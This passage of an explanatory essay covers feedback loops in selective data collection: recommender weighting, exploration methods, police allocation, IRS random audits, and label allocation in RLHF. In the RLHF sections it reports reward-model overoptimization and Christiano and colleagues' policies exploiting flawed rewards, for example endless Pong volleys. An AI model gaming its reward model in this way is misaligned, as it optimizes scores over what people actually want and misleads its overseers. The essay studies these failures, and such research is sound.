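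*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) warns that weighting is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the probabilities are correct, and calls checking them an open problem in complex cases such as exposure. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, however, weighting with even poor estimates of the probabilities gave better results than ignoring selection.

These tests involve a single round of choices. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, extend the method to a platform that retrains repeatedly. They point out that past clicks affect the next recommendation only through the model's current estimate of each user's tastes. The platform has that estimate, so it can compute how likely it was to recommend each item at each step and weight the response accordingly.

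Many platforms never recommend the same item to a user twice, so an item's selection probability is zero once it has been shown. Krauth and colleagues deal with this by reusing the user's earlier response in later steps. They have to assume that her response would not have changed and that every item had some chance of reaching her at some point.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, their method reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 without correction to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. But the simulated recommender may have made this easier than a real one would. Each item in a user's top 100 was only ten times as likely to appear as each of the other 900, so nearly half of the early recommendations came from outside the top 100. On a platform that hardly ever showed those other items, the weights would be far larger and the estimates noisier.

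In two other simulated environments, the correction also improved accuracy, though a model trained on randomly chosen items was more accurate still in most cases. The correction made different users' recommendations less alike in the environment built from MovieLens data but more alike in the one designed by Chaney and colleagues, where training on random items also made them more alike. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback does not always cause homogenization and may sometimes reduce it. A platform that wants variety therefore cannot rely on accurate records to produce it.

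### Three ways to explore

Exploration supplies observations that weighting cannot, by sometimes choosing an option in order to learn about it.

Suppose officers have made 12 discoveries in 100 visits to area A, and one in 10 visits to area B. The estimated rates are 12% and 10%, so a department that follows its best estimate always goes to A. But ten visits are too few to estimate B's rate accurately, and the true rate could easily be 20%.

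The simplest remedy is a fixed random share. On 10% of days the department tosses a coin between the areas, which sends 5% of all patrols to B. If B's rate really is 10%, this costs about one discovery in every 1,000 patrols. But learning is slow. If B's true rate is 20%, it would take about 100 visits to measure it to within 8 percentage points, and a single officer would need five and a half years to make them. (Developers can use the same device in AI training by reserving some human labels for randomly chosen outputs.)

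An upper confidence bound gives B a larger bonus because B has had fewer visits. With a bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, A scores 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 and B scores 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42. The officer goes to B and, if B's discovery rate stays at 10%, keeps going there until B has had about 70 visits. Most versions also let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of patrols, so the department eventually checks a neglected area again.

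Thompson sampling draws one plausible rate at random for each area and compares them. With no prior reason to favour any rate, B wins this comparison about 59% of the time here, mainly because so many rates are still plausible for it. As visits to B accumulate, the plausible range narrows, and if B really is worse, it wins less and less often.

The choice between these methods affects how useful the records are later. A fixed random share or Thompson sampling gives each area a selection probability that the department can compute and use to weight the records. An upper confidence bound usually picks one area with certainty, so every other area has a selection probability of zero that day. It may learn faster than a fixed random share, but its records are harder to correct.

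### What exploration was worth to Google

Ordinary platform experiments underestimate the benefit of exploration because of interference between the treatment and control groups. The treated users watch the unproven videos, but the recommender can also show the control group any that turn out to be hits.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem at Google by splitting the videos as well as the users. For instance, 5% of users see only a random 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users see only a different 5%. All videos by the same creator go to the same group. The shares have to match, because 5% of users exploring the entire catalogue would give each video too little attention to matter.

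The experiment ran on one of the largest short-video platforms. In the treatment group, the recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos and filled the rest as usual. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to the reserved places. Su and colleagues counted how many videos went on to succeed, using only responses received after that point so that the extra exposure would not directly inflate the result.

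| Positive responses after leaving the reserved places | Period | More videos reaching this level than in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The result is strong evidence that the ordinary recommender was missing videos that many people would like, as happened to video Y. Exploration gave obscure videos more viewers and also raised the number of major hits by about half. The gap in early successes widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the treatment group making more videos that found an audience.

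Whether viewers benefited is less certain. Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks, rather than tracking users' long-term satisfaction as the catalogue grew. Fewer of these users had satisfying visits, according to the platform's own predictions of survey answers, and the loss grew with time and with the number of videos hidden. They infer that adding successful videos would raise satisfaction, though they note that the benefit might level off. However, hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so it could hurt satisfaction more than adding an equal number of new hits would help.

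In a separate six-week test with a form of Thompson sampling, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. This shows that recommending uncertain content need not reduce engagement in the short run, although Su and colleagues say it often does. Because the test split only the users, it did not measure any benefit from a larger stock of successful videos.

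### Learning from crimes that officers catch

Exploration is harder to justify in policing, where it means patrolling a neighbourhood partly to collect data. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, ask how much of it a department needs. In their main model, each officer can catch one offender a day, and offenders escape only if they outnumber the officers in their district. If five officers catch three people, the department knows there were exactly three offenders, but if they catch five, it knows only that there were at least five. The goal is to catch as many offenders as possible while giving offenders in every district nearly the same chance of being caught. This is a different standard from sending patrols in proportion to crime.

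Their first result on learning is discouraging. If the number of offenders can follow any pattern, an algorithm that guarantees a nearly fair allocation must at some point repeatedly send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents. With fewer officers, it could not distinguish a district with occasional moderately bad days from one with occasional catastrophic days, because the officers would catch as many offenders as they could in either case.

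The problem becomes manageable if daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random events in which the average determines the probability of every count. Even one officer is then enough to estimate a district's average. An officer who catches somebody on 63% of days is in a district that averages one offender a day, and 86% corresponds to an average of two. Elzayn and colleagues prove that a department can start with an even split, use the best current estimates each day, and still converge on the best fair allocation. If the calculation would leave a district with no officers, the department must repeat the previous day's allocation.

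The method was tested on crimes reported to the Philadelphia police between 2006 and 2016. The counts roughly followed a Poisson distribution, and the algorithm converged quickly. The department would need less exploration because the method relies on assumptions about crime and officers. If officers in one district overlook half the offenders, for example, the algorithm will underestimate crime there no matter how long it runs.

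### Surveys and random audits

Another way to check a system is to measure outcomes through a process that its allocation rule does not control. A victim survey asks a random sample of residents about crimes against them, reported or not. The answers show how much crime occurs and what share reaches the police. That share works as a selection probability. In the earlier example, the two districts had 20 and 24 reported burglaries, with reporting rates of 20% and 40%. Dividing each count by its rate gives 100 and 60 burglaries, which ranks the districts correctly.

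Surveys are expensive and imprecise. If 5% of households in a district are burgled each year, a sample of 400 households will typically give an estimate between 3% and 7%. That is enough to reveal a large distortion between districts, but useless for ranking 500-foot-wide boxes each morning. Victim surveys also miss offences without a victim, such as drug possession, for which Lum and Isaac had to use a health survey.

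Tax authorities can measure underpayment by auditing returns at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It uses these audits to estimate the tax gap (the difference between what people owe and what they pay) and to train a model that picks returns for targeted audits. The IRS does not feed the results of the targeted audits back into the model, so it avoids the loop but loses what the model could learn from them. Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and their number has been falling.

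Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both find underpaid tax and estimate underpayment across the population. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate each algorithm choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Their method predicts how much each taxpayer underpaid, groups the returns by predicted amount, and picks groups at random, favouring those with higher predictions. It then picks a return at random from the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of being audited, so Horvitz-Thompson weighting can estimate underpayment for the whole population.

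The table shows results from 20 simulations on different samples of the data. Bias is the average error in estimated underpayment, and spread is the standard deviation of that error. The last column gives the share of audits that found less than $200.

| How the algorithm chooses audits | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
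| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| 10% at random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% at random, estimate from those audits alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random within risk groups, for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random within risk groups, for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

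The differences in revenue between the targeted methods are within the margin of error, so some randomness cost little revenue. Choosing only the highest predictions did surprisingly well, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that the tax returns varied enough from year to year to provide exploration by accident. The replay also started every algorithm with two years of random audits. Other systems may lack either advantage.

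The steadier version of their method raised 3.2 times as much as random audits, with 1.7 times the spread. They prefer it to the model-based estimates because it is unbiased in theory, and they consider this essential for many public uses. For a single year, however, their method is less accurate. Its typical error, combining bias and spread in the usual way, is about 25%, compared with 10% for the model-based estimate with a 10% random share. The case for unbiased estimates is stronger over several years, because random errors tend to cancel out while a bias can persist unnoticed.

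The upper confidence bound unexpectedly chose more taxpayers with incomes above $1 million than the method that used predictions alone, without raising more money. Predictions for these taxpayers were less certain, so the method gave them a larger bonus. But some of that uncertainty may have come from amounts that are inherently hard to predict, and more audits would not reduce that part. A police department using the same method could over-patrol an area simply because its crime is erratic.

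All of this comes from past audits, so it cannot show how taxpayers would respond if the IRS adopted one of these methods.

### Which remedy suits which loop

| Remedy | What the operator needs to know | Main cost | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping or weighting records | The true selection probabilities, all above zero | Lost data or noisy estimates | Records skewed by the system's own choices |
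| Fixed random share | Which options are available | Some choices that look worse, and slow learning | The same, including options the system had abandoned |
| Upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling | How uncertain each estimate is | Some choices that look worse, and attention to erratic options | Neglect of options with few records |
| Assuming a form for the data, as Elzayn and colleagues do | How the counts vary from day to day | Wrong estimates if the assumption fails | Records cut off by limited capacity |
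| Victim surveys | Whom to sample | Money, and little local detail | Uneven patrols and uneven reporting |
| Random audits | Whom to sample | Money, and a burden on innocent people | Skewed selection of cases |

For a platform, few remedies are better than choosing a small share of recommendations at random and logging the probabilities, because showing someone an unpromising video does little harm and makes the other records easier to correct. A police department has more reason to pay for surveys, because they are the only remedy in the table that can reveal unequal reporting and they don't require sending officers anywhere.

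These remedies correct the data a system records, and they work less well when the system has changed what the data describe. If two years of recommendations have made a user love woodworking, perfectly weighted clicks will show that she loves it. To find out what she would have liked without those recommendations, the platform needs to compare her with similar users from whom it withheld them for just as long. Preventing the change requires other measures, such as capping repetition or expanding the catalogue fast enough to make repetition rare.

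Patrols that deter crime raise a similar difficulty, because even an accurate record does not show how many burglaries they prevented. Each day, the department can leave a random selection of high-risk boxes without a patrol and compare the burglaries that residents report there with those reported in patrolled boxes. This would measure how many burglaries the patrols prevent, but it would also allow some burglaries that a patrol would have stopped.

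## The same loop in choosing which AI outputs people label

An AI model can write far more answers than people can read, so its developers have to choose which ones people judge. The choice matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, because people's judgements of a few answers shape how the model writes all the others. Developers call the model being trained the policy.

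A round of RLHF begins with the policy writing two or more answers to each of many prompts. People compare a limited number of pairs and mark the better answer in each. From these labels, developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r, and then they train the policy to write answers with high scores. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

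σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from Jiang and colleagues' click model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that adjusts the policy from the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

According to *PILAF* (2025), developers in practice repeat the process with fresh answers from the latest policy. This is called on-policy labelling, and it means that the answers being labelled change as the policy changes. Suppose the answers fall into two regions, long (A) and short (B), and the first reward model underrates short answers. Training then makes short answers rarer, labellers see fewer of them, and the next reward model has less evidence to correct the error. If the first reward model had overrated short answers, the policy would have written many of them and labellers would soon have marked them down. The woodworking recommender had the same asymmetry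 between underrating and overrating.

### Matching the parts

| In policing | In labelling | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Districts | Regions, meaning kinds of output | Developers have to define the regions themselves |
| Patrols | Labels | A label costs minutes, not a shift |
| Discovered incidents | Errors that labellers find | Developers try to train the errors away |
| The historical crime file | The first reward model and the labels behind it | The reward model also scores outputs unlike any in its labels |
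| Reported incidents | Complaints from users | They begin only once people use the model |

Developers could let these parts drive the next round of labels in two ways, and the resulting loops behave differently.

One rule allocates labels to regions in proportion to the errors labellers have already found there, as the urn model does with patrols. Suppose 10% of the answers in each region contain an error, and the file holds 60 errors from A and 40 from B, so A gets 600 of the next 1,000 labels. If the developers also train the policy to avoid the errors already found, and this halves the error rate in A, the 600 labels there find only 30 errors, while the 400 in B still find 40. A's share of the file falls to 53%, or to 43% if the developers count only the latest round. The loop is balancing because labels lead to repairs that reduce errors, just as patrols can deter crime. If training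 fails to remove the errors, the original imbalance persists, as it did in the policing example.

The other rule is on-policy labelling, in which people label whatever the policy now produces, regardless of past errors. Errors found in short answers lower those answers' scores, so the policy produces fewer short answers and fewer of them get labelled. This is the opposite of what happens in predictive policing, where discovering a crime in a district brings more patrols.

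### Ten rounds of 1,000 labels

In a hypothetical example, developers buy 1,000 labels in each of ten rounds, and each label judges one answer. Region B makes up 50% of the policy's output in the first round, and its share halves each round after that. If the developers choose all the answers to label by sampling from the policy's output, B gets about 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, including about one in the last round.

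Now suppose the developers reserve 10% of each round's 1,000 labels and split them evenly between the two regions. They allocate the other 900 by the same policy as before.

| Round | B's labels, all following the policy | B's labels, with the 10% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 275 |
| 5 | 31 | 78 |
| 10 | 1 | 51 |
| All ten | About 1,000 | About 1,400 |

The reserve takes about 400 of A's 9,000 labels. If 10% of the policy's short answers in the last round have a serious fault, the chance that labellers see at least one case rises from about 10% to over 99% with the reserve. They would still probably miss a fault that affects only one short answer in a hundred.

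When people compare pairs of answers instead of rating single ones, the developers also have to consider which answers to pair. If they draw both answers from the policy at random, only about two of the last round's 1,000 comparisons pair a long answer with a short one. The preference formula depends only on differences between scores, so comparing long answers with each other gives no direct evidence about how short ones should score against them. A reserve meant to correct an underrated region should therefore include pairs with one answer from that region and one from outside it.

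The steady halving is an assumption, and whether anything like it happens depends partly on how developers train the policy. They usually penalize it for moving away from a reference version. The ideal result, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, write it, is a policy with

π*(a) ∝ π_0(a) × e^(r(a)/γ)

where π_0 is the reference policy and γ is the strength of the penalty. If B scores lower than A by 0.69γ, its odds against A halve, and its share falls from 50% to 33%. If the developers go back to the original model as the reference in every round, and the gap in scores stays the same, B's share stays at 33% and it gets 3,500 of the 10,000 labels. If they use the latest policy as the reference each time, the odds halve again in every round. B then gets about 1,260 labels in all and two in the last round.

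### The case for following the policy

A burglary on an unpatrolled street still has a victim, but an error in an answer the policy no longer produces harms nobody. If B makes up 0.1% of the output, 0.1% of the labels may be the right share given the true rates. On-policy labelling becomes a runaway loop only if the policy moved away from B for a bad reason, such as a mistake in the reward model.

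Labels on old outputs can also mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained models to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what the task rewarded, and maximizing its score could produce what they call "bizarre behavior". In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. The mechanism does not depend on model size, although these models were tiny by current standards.

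Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why collecting more of the early labels does not solve the problem. A reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere will match it best on the kinds of answers in its training data. Once the policy produces different kinds of answers, a reward model with different errors would fit better, but training would not find that model even with unlimited labels on the first policy's answers. The reward model's score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

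Kim and colleagues prove that labeling each new policy's answers can also reduce the number of labels needed, assuming that human choices fit the preference formula exactly and that training can reach the right policy. Getting within an error of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² if people label only the first policy's answers, but proportional to ln(1/ε) if they label each new policy's answers. At an error of 1%, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6. Each better policy produces more informative answers to label.

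The proof requires each batch to be large enough for the policy's coverage of the target, which matters for neglected regions. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the answers vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the policy that supplies them. With only two regions, the variation is p(1 − p), where p is B's share. If the target is an even split and B's share has fallen to about 0.1%, the ratio is 0.25 to 0.00098, or about 256, where 1 would be ideal. The batch size must exceed the highest value this ratio could take.

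### The case for coverage

The policy may return to a region it has left. In the example, the developers might add a version for phones, or users might start asking for short answers. The reward model would then score short answers based on labels that people gave many rounds earlier to a different policy's answers. Labellers' standards may also have shifted since then, much as repeated recommendations can shift a user's tastes.

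On-policy labels also cannot show that a region deserved more attention if the policy never visits it. When B's share is 0.1%, there is a 38% chance that a batch of 1,000 labels contains no short answers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs based on cases like this, where the starting policy almost never tries the best option. Any method that starts by sampling from such a policy may need an enormous number of labels to discover that option. They propose a hybrid that chooses some of the answers by a design fixed before training. In their model, the hybrid no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage and converges in two rounds. The theory therefore supports sampling from the policy once it has reasonable coverage, and using designed labels when it doesn't.

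Reweighting old labels does not restore coverage, although it resembles the correction for patrols. Ackermann and colleagues weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the first one to produce those two answers. The arithmetic is similar to Horvitz and Thompson's weighting, but its target is the current output. For example, if short answers have fallen from 50% to 0.1% of the output and nothing else has changed, a comparison of two long answers gets a weight of about 4, while a comparison of a long answer with a short one gets about 0.004. Old labels involving short answers therefore count for less as the policy stops producing such answers, whereas the patrol correction gives more weight to data from the neglected district.

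Ackermann and colleagues achieved that aim on summarization and chatbot tasks, getting better policies than standard RLHF without any new labels. But weights on whole answers can vary widely, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If the current policy is 5% more likely to choose each of 100 fragments, the ratio for the whole answer is about 130. A common response is to raise the weights to a power below 1, which makes them steadier but reintroduces some bias. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another method that needs no new labels. It adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers during training, and the paper reports that this made training faster.

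### What experiments have found

The closest experiment to the ten-round example is in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting preferences over the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. The models they trained were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models.

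Retraining the reward model narrowed the gap between its scores and the simulated labeller's, although the gains levelled off after the third round and some overoptimization remained. When Wolf and colleagues trained the first-round policy far from its starting point, the simulated labeller's scores for its answers fell below zero. With retrained reward models, those scores stayed above zero.

Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the newest, but it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed labels from all the rounds but held the total constant, the mix did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from the amount of data rather than from old labels preserving coverage.

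The result closest to lock-in came when each round of training continued from the latest policy. The policy overoptimized in the second round and did not recover, and its average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model each round, with the same rule for mixing labels, kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A less varied policy also supplies less varied answers to label, so a feedback loop could have contributed, but the policy may instead have become too rigid to learn even from good labels. The experiment did not track which kinds of answers were labeled, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

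Other researchers try to pick the most useful comparisons within each round, a practice called active learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) explains that they do this because some labels need an expert, as in medical advice, and some pairs improve the reward model more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem and adds that developers can choose which people to ask as well as which answers to show.

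The results have been mixed from the start. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. *ActiveDPO* (2025) tested an earlier selection method in experiments that chose 50 items per round. That method did well on the language model Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2.

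In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random choice with one active method on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picked the prompts on which the model being trained was least certain, then the pairs of answers predicted to differ most in quality. Other AI models judged the answers. The active method did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The extra time would matter less if the labels came from expensive experts, but only if the choice of pairs improved the result.

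The active method did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness. The model's accuracy on standard tests hardly changed with active selection, but with random selection it fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed completely. With a weak judge, models could also win more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of accuracy, so a team that watched only the judge's verdicts would have missed the damage.

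In this experiment, random selection meant choosing at random from answers the current policy wrote. Neither method could pick a kind of answer the policy had stopped producing, so the result is not evidence against reserving labels for neglected regions.

No published study appears to have shown a runaway loop in label allocation like the one in predictive policing. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their labels may have been concentrated in narrow parts of the games, but because of their contractors' uneven pace of work. They give this as one possible reason why the policy sometimes learned less from human labels than from simulated ones.

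### Bias from choosing informative examples

Labels that a team chose for their usefulness no longer represent the whole set of outputs. If labellers mostly see difficult answers, the policy's measured error rate will be too high. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. Suppose a team will label M items from a pool of N, one at a time, and q is the probability with which it chose the item it labelled at step m. The weight for that item is

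1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

If every remaining item was equally likely to be selected, the weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first item selected gets a weight of about 0.19 if it was ten times as likely as average to be selected, and about 1.9 if it was half as likely. As in policing, every item needs some chance of selection.

Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved a simple linear regression but made neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits slightly worse. A flexible model tends to fit its training examples too closely, which makes its error look smaller than it is, while a focus on difficult examples makes the error look larger. These two biases partly cancelled out, and the weights removed only the second. The result may not apply to reward models, since the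 networks were small and the task was image classification. Measuring a finished model's error rate does not involve this trade-off, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights for that purpose.

They also cite a warning that a dataset becomes tied to the algorithm that selected it, and often stays in use after that algorithm is replaced. A team that trains a new policy on old labels is using examples that suited the old policy, much as old click logs favour old recommenders.

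### Models trained on their own outputs

In all the loops so far, the system chooses which cases to observe, but the answers come from outside it. The loop is stronger when a model also supplies the answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models whose training data grow each round by m examples labelled by humans and k examples labelled by the latest model.

They prove that the loop can stay bounded. If each training run adds at most δ to the bias in its data, and larger datasets do not make this worse, the total added bias never exceeds

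δ × (m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ when people label half the new examples and 5δ when they label a fifth. The steady supply of human labels has the same role as reported incidents in the urn, because the loop cannot alter either.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Suppose two-thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives its best guess labels everyone a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurse labels. A model that guesses "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the proportion right. The two ways of allocating patrols in the invented city differed in the same way.

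Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly fit this pattern.

| Task | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, half of them dogs | Rise in the share that the model labels as dogs | 0 | +0.8 points after 90 rounds |
| Describing who does what in a photograph | Share labelled female, in activities where the true share is about 70% | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| Completing text by sampling | Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
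| Completing text by searching for the likeliest wording | Quotation marks per completion | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In all four cases, the model labelled 80% of the new examples. For the photographs, the first model was 20 points too high, so the formula's limit on added bias is 100 points, which is too high to be useful. In the last row, the bias exceeded the estimated limit. Taori and Hashimoto had calculated δ from the first model's error, and they had no guarantee that later models would stay within it.

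These experiments show that a loop can amplify a bias when a model's answers replace people's, but not that it would when people supply all the labels. They are more relevant to teams that use one AI model to judge another. Kim and colleagues note that repeatedly training on the same AI judge's verdicts can lead to overfitting or degeneracy. If the judge always misses the same kind of error, it will miss it in every region, even when the labels are spread evenly.

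### Where the comparison with patrols fails

AI developers know far more about how their data was selected than a police department does. A language model computes the probability of every answer it writes, so its developers can log those probabilities.

Developers can also sample a neglected region without having people read many answers. If short answers have fallen to 0.1% of the output, the policy has to write about 51,000 answers to produce 50 short ones, but a program can pick those out by length, so people need to read only those 50. Asking the policy for short answers would be quicker still, though answers written on request may differ from those it writes unprompted. Regions that nobody has named or that no program can recognize, such as subtly misleading advice, are harder to sample. Splitting the reserved labels evenly between long and short answers doesn't help with those regions,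 and if there were 1,000 regions instead of two, 100 reserved labels would reach at most a tenth of them in each round.

Labels on one kind of output can improve a model's behaviour on others, whereas officers in one district learn little about crime in another. If labellers mark down false claims in long answers, the reward model may learn to mark them down in short ones too. Neglecting some kinds of output may therefore do less harm than neglecting a district does in policing, though mistakes can spread in the same way.

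The items also change with the model. Ensign and colleagues assume that a street's crime rate stays the same, so data from visits years apart can be combined into one estimate. But the short answers in round ten come from a different policy than those in round one. In the example, the reserve gives B 500 labels over the ten rounds. If they all described the same policy, they would measure a 20% error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. But only about 51 of B's labels describe the final policy, and they measure its error rate to within about 11 points.
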